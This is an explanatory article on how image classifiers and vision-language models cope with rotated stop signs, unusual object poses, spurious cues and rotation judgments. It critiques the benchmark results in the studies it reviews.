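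A trained network has filters for many directions because edges in photographs run in all directions, so some filter in the first layer will still respond strongly to a tilted edge. The difficulty comes in the later layers, which combine edges into arrangements. The top of an upright stop sign, for instance, is a level edge with a sloping edge at each end. When the sign tilts, different filters respond in different places, and the network has to learn this tilted arrangement separately. If every training sign is upright, learning it would not lower the loss on any training picture.

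*Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) reports evidence that rotation does degrade the features in later layers. The researchers used features from a late layer of AlexNet to search a collection of photographs for matches to a query image. Unsurprisingly, the search got worse as they rotated the query and left the collection upright. But it also got worse, though more slowly, when they rotated both by the same angle. The features must have become less informative, because the search should have worked as well as before if rotation merely replaced one consistent set of features with another.

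### The octagon and the letters

How much a tilt matters should depend on which part of the sign the network uses. The sides of a stop sign face in eight directions, 45° apart. A tilt of 45° moves each side to where its neighbour was, so the outline is unchanged. The outline changes most at a tilt of 22.5°. Even then, each side is only 22.5° from a direction that a side of the upright sign faces, so the edge filters keep at least cos 22.5°, or 0.92, of their response.

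The outline doesn't move far either. At 22.5°, each corner lines up with where the middle of a side was, but is about 8% further from the centre, which is 1.3 pixels on a sign 32 pixels across. A letter near the end of the word, about 10 pixels from the centre, moves further: 3.7 pixels at 22.5° and 7.3 pixels at 45°. The letters are only about 11 pixels tall.

The word STOP looks the same again only after a full turn. A third possibility is that the network uses the pale horizontal band that the letters form across the red, rather than the individual letters. This band looks the same after half a turn.

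The table gives the response that edge filters tuned to the upright sign would keep at each tilt.

| What the network uses | 15° | 22.5° | 45° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octagonal outline | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pale horizontal band | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Strokes of the letters | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.00, but the word is upside down |

A network that relied on the outline should have slight trouble around 22.5° and 67.5° and none at 45° or 90°. One that relied on the band should do worst at 90° and recover when the sign is upside down. One that relied on the letters should get worse up to about 90° and not fully recover until the sign is upright again.

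These predictions come from geometry rather than experiments. A real network combines thousands of filters, most of them less tidy than these, and it may use the outline, the band and the letters together.

In *Automated Dependence Plots*, Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a collection of sign photographs in 43 classes, and it reached 97% accuracy on the test set. They then edited a picture of a stop sign in five ways (rotation, blur, brightness, saturation and contrast) and plotted the network's score for "stop" as each edit, or mixture of edits, grew stronger. Using a search program, they found that rotation made the score fall and rise again the most. The network failed when the sign was partly rotated but worked again when the sign was almost upside down.

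Inouye and colleagues conclude that the network used a white horizontal region and ignored the letters. That matches the middle row of the table. A network that used only the outline should have recovered much earlier, at 45°, and one that used the letters should not have recovered at all. But the network can't have relied on the white region alone, because GTSRB also contains the no-entry sign, a white bar on a red disc, which it had to distinguish from the stop sign. The plot shows one network's score on one sign, so we can't infer from it how often a tilt of, for example, 40° causes an error.

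### Training with small tilts

Adding rotated copies of the training pictures should help, at least for the angles in those copies. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) and the company LatticeFlow, tested two networks trained in this way in *Robustness testing of AI systems*. They trained both on the 39,209 training pictures in GTSRB, randomly rotating the pictures by up to 15° either way, cropping them and altering their colours. One network had already learned from ImageNet and reached 99.0% accuracy, while a smaller one trained from scratch reached 97.4%.

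They graded each network with a robustness score, the share of test signs that the network labels correctly under every version of a change within a set range. If the network mislabels a sign at even one angle in the range, that sign counts as a failure. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. Suppose we test each sign at every whole degree from −15° to 15°, which is 31 angles, and the network mislabels each sign at exactly one of them. The network is then right 97% of the time at a randomly chosen angle, but its robustness score is zero.

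Both networks scored at least 93.9% on rotation, so each failed at some angle on at most one sign in sixteen. That is a good result on such a strict test. But it probably applies only to small tilts, so we can infer little from it about a sign leaning at 40°. Berghoff and colleagues explain the score with an example about rotations of up to 15°, the same limit they used in training. At 15°, an edge filter still keeps 97% of its response.

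They also report that the networks' robustness to a change partly depended on whether similar changes had occurred in training. The training pictures had no such stickers, and both networks did very badly when the researchers added one to each sign. High accuracy on ordinary pictures did not guarantee robustness. When the researchers allowed small changes to every pixel, the smaller network still recognised about half the signs, while the more accurate one recognised almost none.

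Changes that are harmless alone can also cause errors together. The robustness score was 94.7% for shifting the sign within the picture and 93.0% for changing its size, but 85.5% for doing both. At most 12.3% of the signs (5.3% plus 7.0%) failed at least one of the single tests, while 14.5% failed the combined test, so at least 2.2% failed only when the two changes were combined. A leaning sign on a real road may also be far away, partly in shadow or half behind a branch, so a score for rotation alone is likely to overstate how well the recogniser would do there.

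Berghoff and colleagues expect car makers' networks to do better than theirs, because car makers have far more resources. That seems likely for rain, glare and dirt, which turn up often in a large collection of road pictures. Improvement on large tilts is less clear, because a million more pictures of upright signs would help little. Car makers would have to collect pictures of leaning signs or make them by rotating existing pictures.

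### A stop sign without the word "stop"

The geometry suggests that a network that used only the outline would cope with tilt quite well, but it could mistake other red, octagonal objects for stop signs. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, found this weakness in YOLOv7, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in pictures. They trained it on European road pictures with four classes (stop signs, speed limits, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights), then altered the signs.

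The detector classified signs with a stop sign's shape and colour but the letters "KFC" as stop signs, with a confidence above 80%. It did the same with a green octagon bearing the word STOP. It therefore needed neither the word nor the red, as long as enough of the other features were present. Colour did have some influence, because confidence fell as the researchers removed red from the picture. A relatively small amount of simulated snow on the upper part of the sign could stop the detector from finding it, while the same amount on the lower part did not. These results suggest that the detector relied on the outline, especially its top.

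One would expect this result from training on only four classes. No other class in the training pictures is a red octagon, so using the letters would not lower the loss. The outline is a core feature of a stop sign, but it isn't enough by itself to rule out a restaurant's advertisement.

These results are weak evidence about sign detectors in general. The detector found all nine labelled stop signs in the test set, but a detector that finds only 72% of stop signs would do the same about one time in twenty. The altered signs were a few chosen examples, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

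Riya and colleagues also varied the angle of the sign. The detector's confidence stayed high beyond 45°, and it began to fail only past 70°. They describe the angle as that of the sign's front relative to the camera, so they seem to have turned the sign away from the camera rather than tilted it. At 70° the sign would appear about a third of its normal width, but its letters would still be upright, so a detector could pass this test and still fail on a sign that leans by 30°.

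### Buses and fire engines in random poses

Researchers have studied angle more thoroughly with 3D computer models of objects, which they can turn in any direction. The best-known study, *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), used 30 detailed models of objects found around traffic, including 20 vehicles. It rendered each object on plain grey, so the background could neither help nor mislead the classifier, an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet.

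The classifier correctly labelled 83.23% of the pictures with views like those in ordinary photographs. When the researchers chose poses at random, with every angle equally likely, it was right in 3.09% of the poses for the median object.

Most of the poses behind the 3% figure would be very unusual on a road. A vehicle on its wheels can face in any direction, but it rarely tips or leans by more than a few degrees. Fewer than 2% of the random poses keep both of those angles within 15° of upright. The poses also varied in distance, and the classifier's correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera, so some of the errors have more to do with size than with angle. The classifier therefore recognises these objects in only a small part of the possible poses, but we can infer very little from the 3% about how many buses it would miss in a day's driving.

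In a further experiment, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses of each object that the classifier had labelled correctly and varied one property at a time, trying 100 new values for each. The figures below are medians.

| Property changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Position, sideways | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Position, up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
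| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (leaning to one side) | 81% | 9.17° |

Moving an object within the picture caused fewer errors than turning it, as one would expect, since convolution applies the same filters at every position but doesn't rotate them. Even so, a shift of two pixels could cause an error, so convolution doesn't guarantee that a network will recognise an object wherever it appears.

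The last column starts from random poses that the classifier happened to get right, and many of them may have been close to the limit of what it could recognise. People sometimes quote the column as if a lean of 9° would make a classifier miss an ordinary bus, but an upright bus seen from the front probably has more margin than those poses.

The classifier did far better on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every direction. This also suggests that unfamiliar views caused the errors, because a fault in the rendering would presumably have affected these objects too.

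Alcorn and colleagues took poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested them on AlexNet and ResNet-50, which were also trained on ImageNet. Both networks got more than 99% of them wrong. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, got 75.5% wrong. The researchers suggest that the datasets may contain too few unusual poses, that even small changes to learned poses may make the networks fail, or both.

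If missing poses are the problem, adding them to the training data should help. The researchers trained AlexNet on the original ImageNet pictures together with misclassified poses of the 30 objects, then tested it on new random poses.

| Objects | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven other objects from the same classes | 99.81% | 89.2% |

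The network learned to recognise those objects from almost any direction, but this hardly carried over to other objects of the same kinds, so it had not learned a general rule that angle is irrelevant. Thirty objects is a very small set, and a much larger one might have worked better. Stop signs are also an easier case than buses, because they are flat and nearly identical. Training a network on rotated pictures of one stop sign therefore covers most of the others.

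### Thirty-eight later networks

The networks in that study were already a few years old when it appeared. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, repeated the test with 38 newer ones, including vision transformers and models trained on billions of images. They chose 17 objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when the objects were within 10° of upright. They then rotated each object around one axis at a time, usually against a natural background.

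Every network did worse on the unusual poses. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average of 29.5, and was lowest when the object was turned by 90°. Results depended heavily on the amount of training data and little on the type of network. The best result came from Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures, including rotated and slanted copies.

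The study also compared three kinds of rotation, which helps with the stop sign:

- the object turns in three dimensions, so that the camera shows a different side of it;
- the object tilts like a clock hand while the background stays upright;
- the whole photograph rotates, background included.

When a sign leans in an upright street, the object tilts while the background stays put. Most networks made slightly fewer errors with this kind of tilt than with a turn in three dimensions, but they still made many. The Noisy Student networks performed very well when the whole photograph was rotated, as photographs had been in their training, but less well when only the object tilted.

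Abbas and Deny think the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright background impairs the best networks. If they are right, a developer training a network to recognise leaning signs would do better to cut out the sign, tilt it and paste it back into the street than to rotate whole photographs. The choice matters less in systems that first find the sign and then pass a close crop of it to a classifier, because the crop contains little background.

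Here too, combining changes lowered accuracy further. When the researchers turned the objects around all three axes and also made them smaller, accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict the combined accuracy by multiplying the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that is right on 90% of turned objects and 80% of small ones should be right on about 72% of those that are both. The German sign networks scored 85.5%, slightly below the 88.1% this rule predicts (94.7% × 93.0%). But the German score is stricter than accuracy, so the rule need not hold for it.

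Accuracy fell less on real photographs. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on a collection filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object, and four of the networks trained on very large collections did almost equally well on both. But someone walking around a chair films it from all sides while it stands upright, so this test contains few of the poses that caused the most trouble.

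### Some signs should not look the same at every angle

Other signs besides the left arrow change meaning when they turn. In much of the world, a give-way sign is a triangle pointing down and a warning sign is a triangle pointing up, so a 60° tilt turns one outline into the other. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) points out the same problem with digits, since a 6 and a 9 become hard to tell apart once they can rotate. A developer therefore has to choose a range of tilts for each sign. For a stop sign, the range could be the full circle, because no other common sign looks like a rotated stop sign.

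A program can try several angles when it is used, instead of training on more of them. It rotates the incoming picture by various amounts, classifies each version and keeps the most confident answer. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) tested this on handwritten digits, using a method based on decision trees rather than a neural network. Accuracy rose a lot for extreme rotations but fell for upright digits, because the program sometimes gave a higher confidence to a version it had wrongly rotated. The paper suggests favouring the upright version unless another one gives a much higher confidence. That would suit road signs, which are usually upright.

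A network can also learn to straighten the picture. Haloi (2015), in *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks*, added spatial transformer layers, which estimate how to shift, turn and rescale the picture before the rest of the network classifies it. The network reached 99.81% on GTSRB, and Haloi describes it as more robust to rotation. The score does not show this, because nearly all the signs in the test set are upright. The layers also learn their corrections from the training pictures, so they have little chance to learn a 45° correction if no training sign leans that far.

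### Many frames and a map

All these experiments give a classifier one picture at a time. A car approaching a junction takes dozens of pictures of the same sign, and some cars also carry a map of where the stop signs are. A critic could reasonably object that a few misread frames won't make such a car run the sign.

The best evidence for this objection comes from research on sticker attacks. An attacker computes the sticker's pattern to make a particular network commit a chosen error, whereas a tilt isn't designed to exploit the network. A network can therefore be robust to ordinary tilts and still fail on a small sticker.

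Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested such attacks on four production car models from leading US brands. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, all meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the car. The attack worked in two of them, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

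The researchers think memory is one major reason. Once the sign recognition in these cars had detected a sign, it stored the sign's type and location until the car had passed it, however long that took. To hide the sign, an attack had to work at every moment when the car might otherwise have detected it. Memory would also help with a leaning sign, because a single correct reading during the approach would be enough.

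Seeing a sign in several frames helps more if the errors vary from frame to frame. Suppose a recogniser reads leaning signs correctly in half of all frames, and the car gets ten frames of each sign. If the errors are independent, the car misses only about one sign in a thousand. But the recogniser could also be right in half of all frames by reading half of the signs correctly in every frame and the other half in none. The car would then miss half of the signs, however many frames it took.

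Tilt is probably closer to the second case. As the car approaches, the sign gets larger and the light and background change, but the sign's tilt stays the same. Larger pictures may help the network recognise some signs that were too small at first, but they won't help if it has never learned the tilted arrangement.

A car's movement towards a sign does not always correct a classifier's misreading. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, put stickers on a real stop sign, filmed it from a moving car and gave every tenth frame to a classifier, which labelled the sign "speed limit 45" in 28 of 33 frames. When they covered the sign with a printed poster that looked like a faded stop sign, the classifier gave the same wrong label in all 37 frames. They had designed these patterns to work at many distances and angles, so an accidental tilt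 may well cause less consistent errors.

Memory can also preserve a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack only has to make a false sign appear once, because the car then stores that sign in memory. If a car misread a leaning stop sign as another sign in one frame, it might keep that reading too.

A map deals with tilt more directly. A sign that a lorry has bent over is still at the same junction, so a car that finds the junction on its map can stop without reading the sign. Maps are less useful for signs that appear after the last update, such as those at roadworks or at a crossing where the traffic lights have failed. Workers often put these signs on portable stands, which probably lean more often than fixed posts, so the map may lack some of the signs that the recogniser is most likely to misread.

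Recent tests of driving systems have concentrated on other questions. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests whether a system obeys signs when its own actions determine what happens next. Its 29 types of scenario differ in what the sign requires, such as giving way, keeping to a speed limit or avoiding a closed road, rather than in the state of the sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a field experiment with a research system, rather than a car on sale, in which a version of CLIP classified 34 real signs and a second model wrote out the rule for each.

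The sticker tests by Wang and colleagues used production cars and found far fewer failures than laboratory studies had suggested. The same could be true of tilt. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that drives a production car towards a stop sign several times, tilting the sign a little further before each run.

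## Large vision-language models: incidental cues and rotated images

A training set of a few thousand or even a million labelled pictures may not include a cow on a beach or a stop sign on its side. Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL, take pictures and text as input and answer in text. They learn from far more pictures, which come from all over the web and almost certainly include many cows on beaches.

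Typically, a vision encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these and the question to predict the answer one piece at a time. Training still favours anything that improves the prediction. Incidental cues can now also come from text, because a language model can learn from writing alone that umbrellas go with rain.

### Errors collected from GPT-4o

A training set the size of the web contains too many correlations to list, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from a model's errors. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, they gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four existing benchmarks, then narrowed down the ones it got wrong.

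| Condition for keeping a question | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers it wrongly | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o, shown the error, blames a spurious correlation and names the cue | 1,717 |
| Human reviewers agree | 194 |
| Adding the cue to generated pictures lowers a model's accuracy by at least 30 points | 124 |

In one of their examples, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine. A model asked about the weather may answer "rainy", taking the umbrella as its cue, when the right answer is "sunny".

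To check whether the cue affected models' answers, Yang and colleagues had a language model write two short descriptions of a sunny scene, one with an umbrella and one without. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, made ten pictures from each description, and people checked that the pictures matched. Yang and colleagues kept the question if the share of correct answers differed between the two sets by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max). For example, a model that answered "sunny" for nine of the ten pictures without an umbrella and four of the ten with one would show a difference of 50 points, which is enough to keep the question.

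This control is weaker than editing the tag out of a horse photograph, because each generated picture shows a different person in a different street. Averaging over ten pictures of each kind removes only some of that variation. If a cue had no effect and each model had a 50% chance of getting each picture right, at least one of the three models would show a 30-point difference about 34% of the time. On that assumption, and if every real cue passed the test, about 87 of the 124 cues would be real and the rest would be due to chance.

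The finished benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 1,364 questions, made up of the 124 original questions and ten more for each, using generated pictures that contain the cue. Some of the cues fit the term "spurious correlation" only loosely. In one category, the model's attention supposedly goes to whatever dominates the picture, and in another it confuses things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a real person. Mistaking a mannequin for a person because they have the same shape is a different problem from taking an umbrella as a sign of rain. About a third of the cues involve things that often appear together, such as ski poles and skiing, and these fit the usual meaning much better.

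### What choosing one model's errors does to the scores

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows seven of them.

| Model and year of release | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
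| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| o3 (2025) | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The paper's headline result is Qwen-VL-Max's score of 37.1% on the original questions, the best among the closed models. Two open models reached 37.9%. Every model did worse than guessing, but much of this is due to how the researchers chose the questions.

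GPT-4o got all of these questions wrong in the first round, so it would have scored zero if it had repeated its answers. Its score of 15.3% (19 of 124 questions) mostly reflects how often its answers changed between runs.

For the other models, the score depends on how far their errors overlap with GPT-4o's. For example, a model that gets 80% of all questions right would also get 80% of the questions GPT-4o missed if its errors were independent of GPT-4o's, and none of them if it made exactly the same errors. The actual scores run from 15% to 38%, so models from different companies share many of GPT-4o's errors. This suggests that something in the pictures misleads all of them.

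The 37.1% does not estimate how often a model relies on an incidental cue. The 124 questions are about 0.2% of those GPT-4o answered, and the 1,717 errors it attributed to such cues are only 3%.

The generated pictures are a fairer test for o3 and o4-mini, because neither was used to choose them. Both models got about half of these right, compared with more than 80% of the ordinary questions. But the ordinary questions use different pictures and cover different subjects, so the generated pictures without the cue would be a better comparison. The main results don't include them.

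Warning the models helped. When the prompt told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, its score on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. GPT-4o had failed these questions with the original prompt, so almost any change of prompt would raise that score somewhat. Its score on the generated pictures rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, which is better evidence that the warning works.

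*SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a way to find cues without starting from one model's errors. One model captions every picture, and another extracts the objects and settings that the captions mention. The method then looks for links between these and the tested model's answers. It can only find cues that the captions mention, and the captioning model may itself report objects that aren't there.

### Training against the cues

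Yang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They split the 124 cues so that the model was tested only on cues absent from the fine-tuning examples. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over five splits.

| Fine-tuning examples | Original questions, unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
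| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Each test had only 25 questions, so the 78.4% is 98 right answers out of 125. Still, a rise of 43 points is too large to be luck, and Llama 3.2 11B improved almost as much, from 41.6% to 80.0%. Practice with multiple-choice questions can't explain Qwen's rise, because fine-tuning on ordinary questions did not help it.

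Yang and colleagues think the models learned to pay more attention to the whole scene. But the models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, since it was wrong in every fine-tuning example with a cue and avoiding it would lower the loss. That rule would also work on new cues, but it would reduce accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on those questions did fall, by 14 points for Qwen and almost 17 for Llama.

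Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the fall occurred because the models had been using shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. The generated pictures without the cue could help decide between the two explanations. With no umbrella in the picture, a model that had learned to look at the whole scene should still answer "sunny", but one that had learned to avoid the obvious answer might not.

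*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries another remedy on newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B from 2026. One version of the method sorts pictures by whether they show an object and whether they show its usual surroundings. It then minimises

loss on the pictures to retain + λ × loss on the pictures to forget,

where λ sets the strength of the forgetting. The pictures to retain show the object without its usual surroundings. The pictures to forget show the surroundings without the object, and for these the second loss falls as the model becomes less likely to report the object. The paper reports fewer errors of this kind, with overall performance as good as before or better in most tests.

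With this choice of pictures, the model could learn the old shortcut in reverse and start to miss cows on grass, because in the two groups the surroundings appear only when the object is absent. The paper reserves pictures with both the object and its surroundings for evaluation, which would reveal a reversed shortcut.

### Objects that usually go together

Vision-language models sometimes report objects that a picture doesn't contain, an error known as object hallucination. One possible cause is that they learn which objects tend to appear together. A model trained on thousands of pictures of keyboards with a mouse beside them might report a mouse whenever it detects a keyboard. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal-HalBench* by editing photographs.

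They replaced an object in a photograph with one that rarely appears in such a scene. Gemini picked the replacement from a list, and an image-editing model painted it in. They removed poor results by hand, which left 1,387 edited pictures made from 757 photographs.

Suppose a photograph shows a keyboard and a monitor but no mouse, and the edit replaces the keyboard with a banana. The benchmark then asks about three objects:

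- The monitor is there before and after the edit. If accuracy drops, the keyboard had been helping the model to find it.
- The mouse is absent both times. If accuracy rises, the keyboard had been prompting false reports of a mouse.
- The banana is there only after the edit. The measure is the share of such objects that the model misses.

The monitor and the mouse both give an average causal effect. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q is the question and X the picture, then

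average causal effect = E[Y | do(X = edited picture), Q] − E[Y | X, Q].

E stands for the average, and "do" means that the researchers edit the picture themselves instead of searching for photographs that already show a banana beside a monitor. The formula therefore gives the change in accuracy that the edit causes. For the monitor, Xu and colleagues reverse the sign so that a larger number always means more reliance on association.

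The last column below is the share of monitors and similar objects that each model missed in the unedited photographs. This share is not one of their measures.

| Model and year of release | Monitor: drop in accuracy | Mouse: rise in accuracy | Banana: missed | Monitor: missed before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 8.1 points | 0.3 points | 21.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% | 20.9% |
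| InternVL2.5-8B (2024) | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B (2025) | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% | 30.0% |

Kimi-VL showed the clearest effect, wrongly reporting about 25% of the absent objects before the edit and about 15% after it. Most of the other changes are a few percentage points, but they may understate how much the models depend on context, because the edit replaces only one object, and the desk and the monitor still suggest a mouse.

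The same pattern could appear even if the model doesn't associate keyboards with mice. If a painted-in banana makes the model more likely to answer "no" to every question, accuracy would fall for the monitor and rise for the mouse. The researchers could test this by replacing the keyboard with a different keyboard, which would leave similar traces of painting but keep the keyboard as a cue.

Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible, citing Qwen2.5-VL, which missed 27.3% of the inserted objects. But it also missed 30.0% of the ordinary objects in the unedited photographs, so it seems to answer "no" too readily in general. It did better than most models on the two measures that compare pictures before and after the edit. InternVL2.5 looks more susceptible, because it missed inserted objects almost three times as often as ordinary ones.

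### Recognising objects in unusual poses

In "Strike (with) a Pose", an image classifier misidentified objects in most random poses, but the study did not measure how well people would do. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models the same test in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object without a background, both upright and in unusual poses. For each picture, the person or model chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%.

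| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 100% | 97.7% |

With no time limit, people took two seconds on average and lost no accuracy on the unusual poses. In the timed tests, a flickering pattern replaced the picture after 40 or 150 milliseconds to interrupt further processing in the brain. At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly on unusual poses as the image classifiers.

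The classifiers made different errors from people who saw the images only briefly, which suggests that they don't simply work like human vision with less time. All the classifiers labelled a rotated stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right even when they saw it for only 40 milliseconds. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline could also be a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that hurried people rely on an object's overall structure, while the classifiers rely on its details. This explanation is plausible but is based on only a few pictures.

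The choice of pictures again lowers the models' scores. Ollikka and colleagues picked almost half of the unusual poses because another classifier, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and they used its wrong answer as the alternative name. The five classifiers scored 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it had not. EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. If the test had contained the same share of failures, the classifiers would have averaged roughly 76% instead of 67%, which is still far below people's scores without a time limit.

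The two Gemini models came close to human accuracy, even on the poses chosen to be difficult. So in 2024 a vision-language model could recognise objects in unusual poses, at least with no background and only two names to choose from. It is unclear why Gemini did so much better than the others, but Ollikka and colleagues mention different training data as one possibility.

### Naming the rotation

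Recognising a rotated object is a different task from working out how far it has turned. The two conflict to some extent, because the output of a perfectly rotation-invariant network contains no information about the angle. To do both, a model has to represent the object and its angle separately.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested only whether models could identify how far a photograph had been rotated. They rotated whole photographs by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° counter-clockwise and asked models to choose the angle. They left out photographs that look much the same at every angle, such as a table from above, because these would make the task unfair. The scores below come from a set of 50 photographs.

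| Model and year of release | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% |
| o3 (2025) | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |

The human scores are a little inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded any photograph that at least two of their three human testers got wrong. Even so, no model came close to the human scores on images rotated by 90° or 270°.

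A model that detected when a photograph was on its side, but chose the direction of rotation at random, would average 50% across 90° and 270°. GPT-5 averages exactly 50%, and the other models except Qwen average between 41% and 47%. A high score at one of these angles may only reflect a tendency to give that answer. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4.1 scored 88% at 90° and 3% at 270°.

Niu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o only whether a sideways photograph had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. It answered "counter-clockwise" more than 80% of the time for both directions and got about half right overall. GPT-5 did better on this simpler question, but the improvement didn't carry over to the main test.

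Voting works around the problem. A program turns the photograph by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model about each copy, and subtracts the added turn from each answer to get a vote on the original angle. If the photograph is at 90°, the four copies are at 90°, 180°, 270° and 0°. If the model is right about the copies at 180° and 0°, both votes are for 90°. If it answers "90°" for both sideways copies, one of those votes is also for 90°, which wins by three votes to one. With voting, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle. But voting takes four runs for every photograph, and this version works only if the photograph has been turned by a multiple of 90°.

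Fine-tuning was less successful. Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs, and its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from almost zero to about 80%. At 90° and 270°, every gain at one angle came with a loss at the other. Niu and colleagues suggest that the vision encoder may fail to preserve the difference between the two rotations, or that the language model may not use it.

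A model doesn't need to name a stop sign's angle to recognise it, so these failures are little evidence of whether it would recognise a leaning sign, which depends on its invariance to rotation. Mithila's (2026) master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, reports that fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on 24 samples, including rotated pictures, made its descriptions completely consistent across angles. This is weak evidence, because 24 samples can't represent photographs in general and the model could give the same wrong description at every angle.

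Newer benchmarks test angle in more detail. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026) tested 24 models, including several from the Qwen3 family, on the orientation of objects in pictures. The closed models did better than the open ones but still poorly overall, and models had particular trouble with questions that needed a precise answer. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests whether models can tell from two views how far an object has turned about its vertical axis, like a car on a turntable. A model's score on this task may not match its score on photographs turned on their side.

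### Predicting how a turned picture will read

A person who sees "68" on a card can work out that it will read "89" when the card is upside down, because each digit turns and their order reverses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, tested whether vision-language models can do this. They used 342 pairs of pictures, with a short string in the first picture and the same string rotated 180 degrees in the second. The models had to read both pictures and also predict the second from the first.

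| Model | Reads the original | Reads the turned version | Predicts the turned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 (2025) | 95.3% | 96.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B (2026) | 96.2% | 96.2% | 2.3% |

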